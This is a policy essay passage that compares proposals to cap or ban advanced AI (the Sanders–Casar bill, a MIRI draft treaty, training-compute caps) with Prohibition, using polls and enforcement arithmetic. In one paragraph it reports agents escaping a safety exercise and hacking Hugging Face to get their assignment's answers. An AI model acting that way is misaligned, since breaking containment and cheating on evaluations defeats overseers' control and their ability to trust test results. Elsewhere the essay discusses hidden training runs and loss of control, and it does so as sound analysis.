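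Moonshot ran the test itself. After the announcement, Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its numbers until it released the weights. Even now, outsiders can test only the version it published. Someone with the weights could also try to train the missing skills back in, though that takes suitable material and expertise.

Competition limits what one careful company can achieve. Moonshot reported that a rival open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7 percent of the same tasks, so a criminal who found K3.1 Pro inadequate could download that one instead. A rule requiring every developer to remove such material would bind only a few companies and place no demands on users, but it would need the Chinese government's help as much as a ban on publication would.

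The House chairmen's proposal for American open models would also reduce the need for cooperation. Companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap and good, and would presumably switch to an American one that was cheaper or better. After repeal, legal liquor drew customers away from bootleggers in much the same way. Switching would address the fear of dependence on China, but a criminal could misuse an American open model as easily as a Chinese one.

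Software companies can meanwhile use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before open models can be used to exploit them. They have roughly 4 to 7 months to do this, going by the AI Security Institute's estimate. The fixes protect anyone who installs the updates, whatever they think about open weights.

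## How far does the comparison hold for a ban or cap on large training runs?

A limit on training would take effect before there were any weights to copy. Few companies can afford the largest training runs, and most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, so the government would at first have few companies to police and a sympathetic public. But developers need less computation each year to reach the same level of ability. To hold AI at one level, a government would have to keep lowering the cap, which would eventually restrict universities and small companies that the rule hadn't affected at first. A single secret run might also defeat the ban, whereas Prohibition could do some good even with thousands of speakeasies open.

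### The Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Superintelligence generally means AI that surpasses people at nearly all mental work. The bill would permanently ban any system that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would also immediately pause work on "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with at least 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place.

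After that, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, four times the maximum under the Jones Law.

The bill's broadest provision covers what it calls precursor characteristics, meaning any that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six listed traits. These include the ability to automate AI research, to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people, and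 to modify the system's own functions.

The bill's sponsors have said that today's models can hack into computers and automate research. Reason, a libertarian magazine, opposes the bill, but its conclusion that the text would outlaw existing AI follows from the sponsors' description. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. A company that keeps a capable open-weight model on its own server to write software might be breaking the law just by possessing it.

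The definition could therefore cause the same kind of trouble as the Volstead Act's limit on beer. Someone who wants to stop companies from building a machine that could overthrow the government may not want to give up a coding assistant. The sponsors seem to have narrowed one definition already. In Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance. When they introduced the bill three weeks later, press accounts described it as covering only systems that exceed human performance.

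Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support it. The full bill uses the term once without defining it, so a narrower law would still need to settle how much help a human researcher may get from AI.

### A treaty and a rising ceiling

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Their organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people know how to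 build it safely.

The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold, and require monitoring of runs above 10^22. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Governments would also restrict research that brought superintelligence closer or made the treaty harder to verify. The drafters admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

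Plan A, the US–China agreement that relies on tracking chips, has a less strict final goal. It would cap AI capabilities and raise the cap gradually, so that superintelligence would arrive in public view over about a decade. From 2030, the two governments would stop large companies from training new open-weight models. In exchange, companies would have to publish the research behind their models so that others with enough chips could build comparable ones.

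According to Astral Codex Ten, the planners expect their plan to leave about ten companies, in three to six countries, each with at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power by 2035. A less idealistic government could adopt the ban on open weights without the duty to share research, which would concentrate power further.

### What the polls measure

In October 2026 the polling partnership AP-NORC found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. In 2025 surveys, the Pew Research Center asked about people's feelings about AI, Gallup asked about rules for it, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, asked directly about superhuman AI.

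| Survey | US adults | Question, in short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited, 38% equally both |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed |
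| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 | When should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% said as fast as possible |

None of these results shows majority support for a permanent ban. A person who thinks AI is developing too fast might want tests before release, protection for jobs, or only a slower pace. Gallup's respondents accepted slower development in exchange for safety rules, which is closer to support for a cap, but the question didn't mention a cap or prison sentences. The 64 percent in the third survey combines people who want to wait for proof of safety with people who never want superhuman AI. The first group might turn against a permanent ban, much as many people who had voted to close the saloons turned against a law that took away their beer.

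Widespread use of AI doesn't prove that people would oppose a cap, either. In July 2025, AP-NORC found that 60 percent of American adults used AI to look for information at least some of the time. A cap on new training would let those people keep the models they had, whereas drinkers in 1920 lost something they already enjoyed. AI users would miss out on better models and any medicines those models helped discover, but people rarely organize to demand something they have never had. A ban on precursor traits would be much more like Prohibition if it covered existing models, because people would lose assistants they already used.

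Supporters of a ban also have different reasons for it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, the right-wing populist and former Trump adviser, are both campaigning against data centers. One voter may worry about electricity bills and another about extinction, and they can agree on slowing AI down only until lawmakers have to define what to ban.

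People who favor regulation already disagree about the bill. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has called for a federal AI agency since 2023 and thinks a pause of several years may be necessary. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes a permanent, unilateral US ban. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but asked for something more measured.

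Supporters reply that nobody consented to the development of superintelligence. They have a point, since a company that risks everyone's life should need more than its shareholders' approval. A statement signed by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, called for a prohibition until there was scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in." Sanders quoted it in the summary of an earlier bill, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). This is a good argument that a ban would be legitimate, but enforcing it would still depend on engineers, companies and foreign governments, and a poll of American adults can't show whether those groups would cooperate.

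### Organized opponents and willing insiders

In August 2025 investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. It opposes candidates who favor what it considers excessive regulation of AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored a state AI safety law. The Anti-Saloon League had used the same method against Governor Herrick in Ohio, making an example of one politician so that others would be afraid to oppose it, but in the case of AI the regulated industry is using the method.

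The industry isn't united, though. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who want stronger rules. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. These promises commit the companies to little as long as nobody else stops. Still, the large brewers of 1917 probably would not have offered to close if their competitors did.

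*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that AI company employees who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill included a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer said that existential catastrophe was the most likely result of the current path. A few endorsements don't show what most employees think, but they matter for enforcement because employees would be the first to know about an illegal run.

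The bill has little chance in the present Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, even when they come from Amodei, Altman and Musk. At the United Nations in September 2026, he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Campaigners are trying to build support in other countries, including Britain, where members of Parliament have also proposed a ban. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators elsewhere on similar laws.

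Support could grow quickly after a disaster. When Sanders announced his bill, he cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. A worse incident might supply the votes for a ban, as the First World War probably did for Prohibition. But some of those votes might come from people who were frightened at the time and wouldn't accept the rule ten years later.

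### How visible is a training run?

Enforcement is much easier when a run is very large. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If it achieves 40 percent of that in practice, it does about 3 × 10^21 operations in three months. The number of chips needed is then

chips = operations in the run ÷ operations per chip.

A training run of 10^27 operations would take about 320,000 H100 chips working together for three months. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw around 450 megawatts, as much as 375,000 American homes use. A company can't hide that from the electric utility, the chipmaker or a satellite that photographs its cooling systems.

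Hundreds of people would also know about the run. Suppose 200 employees know that it is illegal and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87 percent. If only ten people know, the chance is about 10 percent. Employees who accept the rule would be more likely to report a violation, so consent would improve enforcement, as it would have in a town with a speakeasy. But a large run needs so many people that even modest support for the rule among them might be enough for someone to report it.

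Large companies also have too much to lose to defy a government openly. In 2026 the United States temporarily banned Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, because officials feared that hackers and terrorists could use it. The government enforced the ban without informants or raids, and let Anthropic release the model again after the company added safeguards.

Small runs are harder to see. A run at the American bill's threshold of 10^25 needs only about 3,200 H100s for three months and 4.5 megawatts of power, which would fit in part of an ordinary data center. Inspectors couldn't identify it from a satellite photograph. They would need records of who owned the chips and what the chips were running, and smugglers have already falsified ownership records.

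### Why the cap has to fall

A cap counts operations, but people who fear superintelligence care about what a model can do. Developers keep improving their training methods and data, so the same number of operations produces a better model each year. If training becomes *g* times more efficient every year, the cap that holds capability constant is

cap after *t* years = starting cap ÷ *g*^*t*.

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a fixed standard had halved about every eight months. That makes *g* about 2.8, or roughly 3. The table applies this to a starting cap of 10^25 operations. It assumes an H100 now rents for $2 an hour and the price of computation falls 30 percent a year, the rate Astral Codex Ten gives for chips.

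| Years after the ban begins | Cap on operations | H100s needed for a three-month run | Power | Cost of the computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts | $14 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1,070 | 1.5 megawatts | $3.2 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 360 | 0.5 megawatts | $760,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 120 | 0.17 megawatts | $180,000 |

At first the rule would apply to companies that can spend $14 million on a single training run. Three years later it would apply to anyone who can spend $180,000 on one, including many university laboratories and start-ups. The chips for that run would use about as much power as 140 homes. A biologist training a model on protein data might need a permit from an agency she had never dealt with. She might accept that, but her views would not have counted when Congress set the first cap.

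The true rate could be quite different. Epoch AI estimated that the halving time was between 5 and 14 months, so the cap would have to fall by a factor of between 6 and about 150 in three years. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, and progress there may not match progress in more dangerous abilities. AI may also be speeding up the research. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company uses AI in its own research.

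If training efficiency also improved twice as fast, it would triple every six months and *g* would be 9. After three years the cap would be about 1.4 × 10^22 operations. Four or five H100s could do that many in three months for about $6,500, so the rule would then apply to serious hobbyists.

A government could leave the cap at 10^25 to avoid binding these people. But with *g* at 3, a legal training run in the third year would match one that takes 27 times as much computation today. Companies could also improve a finished model's results by running it longer on each problem, which a limit on training doesn't cover. A fixed cap would slow AI progress without stopping it, which may be enough for someone who only wants time to prepare.

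The draft treaty restricts research to try to keep *g* small. Its low threshold for registering chips also gives some margin. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to do 10^24 operations. But if training became 27 times more efficient, the same cluster could produce an equivalent model in about ten weeks.

Stopping the research would make that less likely, and a ban on large runs might itself slow progress, since researchers often need large experiments to find out which methods work. But to stop the research, the government would have to tell scientists what they may study. This would need the willing help of a much larger profession than controls on chips would, because chips have to be made in factories, while anyone can think of a better training method.

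Spreading a run over many places is another way to hide it. Astral Codex Ten puts the largest successful decentralized run at about 0.1 percent of the size of a leading company's run. If a leading run uses 10^27 operations, 0.1 percent of it is 10^24, which is still well over the cap in the third year of the table.

### What one secret run could do

Prohibition could do some good even if only some people obeyed it, but a rule meant to prevent superintelligence would fail the first time anyone built one. Nineteen laboratories could obey the rule and still not prevent a twentieth from building a system that nobody can control.

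Suppose each group that could build such a system has a 2 percent chance per year of doing so without getting caught. With 5 groups, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 percent a year. With 20 groups it is 33 percent, and with 100 it is 87 percent. The cap falls because more groups become able to do something dangerous, so enforcement has to improve as the number of groups to watch grows.

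Not every violation would be a catastrophe, since a run slightly over the cap would produce a model only slightly better than the legal ones. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, but suppose it is 10^28 operations with today's methods. The 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers have probably taken to China would need more than fourteen months to do that, and they would all have to be in one network instead of scattered among hundreds of buyers. A cap set well below the danger level gives inspectors time to find a violator, but that time shrinks as methods improve. If training became 27 times more efficient, the same chips would need only about 16 days.

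The most likely violator is probably a government. A company's executives can go to prison, but a state that runs a secret project protects the people working on it and can punish informants. Its chance of being punished is close to zero unless other countries are willing to impose sanctions or use force, and its expected gain is enormous if its leaders believe that the winner of the AI race will dominate the world.

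### The case for being able to stop

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, bases the case for restraint on the time it takes to make advanced AI safe. If developers build the next, more powerful generation before they have had enough time, they may lose control. Automated safety research would help, but automated researchers need some time too. He writes that opponents of restraint who admit a slowdown might be necessary for human survival are in effect planning to die if it is.

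He therefore wants governments to be able to slow AI down before they know whether they will need to, which he calls "building the brakes." This is easier to defend than an immediate permanent ban, because people would have to accept only inspections and records now, and the larger sacrifice would wait until the evidence is stronger. It also avoids the drys' mistake of putting a strict rule in the Constitution, where later majorities could hardly change it.

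Carlsmith also disputes the common view that countries have no choice but to race. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If your rival is rushing, you do better to rush too, because the risk is lower and you would rather win than lose. But if your rival is waiting, rushing raises the risk from 10 percent to 50, so you do better to wait.

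Both racing and waiting can therefore be stable, depending on what each side expects of the other. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model of law-breaking, towns under the same law can likewise be mostly obedient or mostly disobedient. Hassabis's offer to pause if others do also fits this pattern. A treaty that let each country verify the other's restraint might not have to force anyone to act against their own interests.

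The example depends on both governments believing the numbers. If one leader thinks the risk of extinction is 1 percent whatever happens, he will want to win the race and has no reason to sign. Carlsmith acknowledges this, and Trump's speech suggests the obstacle is real. A government can't consent to a rule against a danger it doesn't believe in, though its beliefs might change.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about regulation within one country. He thinks a company taking a meaningful risk with every human life should have to prove its work is safe at least as thoroughly as a nuclear power station or an airline does. But he warns that international restraint could concentrate power over AI in a few hands, or give an advantage to authoritarian governments that cheat. Badly designed rules could also cause a backlash and discredit better ones. He thinks even a limited or temporary slowdown could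 do a lot of good, but he wouldn't support every slowdown.

### Would a pause backfire?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued against a pause in a September 2023 essay, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She said that safety researchers learn by testing their ideas on real systems, so a pause would leave them working with outdated models. She also expected a pause to push development underground or into countries with looser rules. When it ended, AI might improve suddenly, because chips and ideas would have accumulated during the pause.

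The falling-cap calculation shows how large that jump could be. If efficiency triples every year during a three-year pause, the first run afterward could match a pre-pause run 27 times its size, even on the same chips. Without the pause, society would have met the same improvement in three smaller steps, with a chance to adjust after each. Plan A's rising ceiling is one way to release the improvement gradually, but regulators would have to keep control while relaxing the rule, when every company will want to move first.

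Belrose's point about safety research has become somewhat weaker since 2023. She worried that a pause would leave researchers stuck with GPT-4, but a pause now would leave them with far more capable models that they still don't know how to align reliably. Her warning that work would move abroad is stronger, at least for a ban in one country. A saloonkeeper in Ohio couldn't serve his customers from Canada, but an AI company can train a model overseas and sell access to it over the internet.

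Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, was more concerned that a pause would never end. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, written for the same debate, he argued that growing efficiency would force governments to enforce the rule ever more strictly. Keeping every country from building advanced AI for decades might require something close to a world government, which could become a tyranny. Meanwhile, people would keep dying of diseases that AI might have helped to cure. Voters can easily overlook these deaths because nobody can name the patients a delayed drug would have saved.

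Jeffrey Heninger, of the research group AI Impacts, replied in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* that bans and crushing regulation have stopped progress in particular industries before, while the rest of society continued much as usual. In nuclear power, for example, American utilities ordered almost no new reactors for about thirty years after the late 1970s, partly because regulation had made them so expensive, and the country didn't become a police state.

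Heninger is right that a strict rule doesn't have to lead to tyranny. But a nuclear power station is as hard to hide today as it was in 1980, while the equipment needed for a given AI model keeps shrinking. A secret reactor would also have made its owner little money. The rules against editing the genes of human embryos may be a closer comparison. Scientists widely accepted them, but in 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had secretly created the first gene-edited babies. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and the rules survived because a few edited babies didn't make it impossible to prevent more. A limit on training runs might not survive a secret run that produced a superintelligence.

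Prohibition gives some support to both sides of this argument. As enforcement failed, the government searched more cars, tapped telephones and lengthened prison sentences, the escalation Barnett fears. But when voters tired of this, they ended the law and kept their other liberties, as Heninger would expect. For most of its fourteen years, the ban reduced drinking without stopping it. A cap on training could survive with similarly partial compliance if it were meant to gain a few years for safety research. That might not be enough if the goal were to prevent superintelligence altogether, and each reduction in the cap would then give more people a reason to vote to end it.
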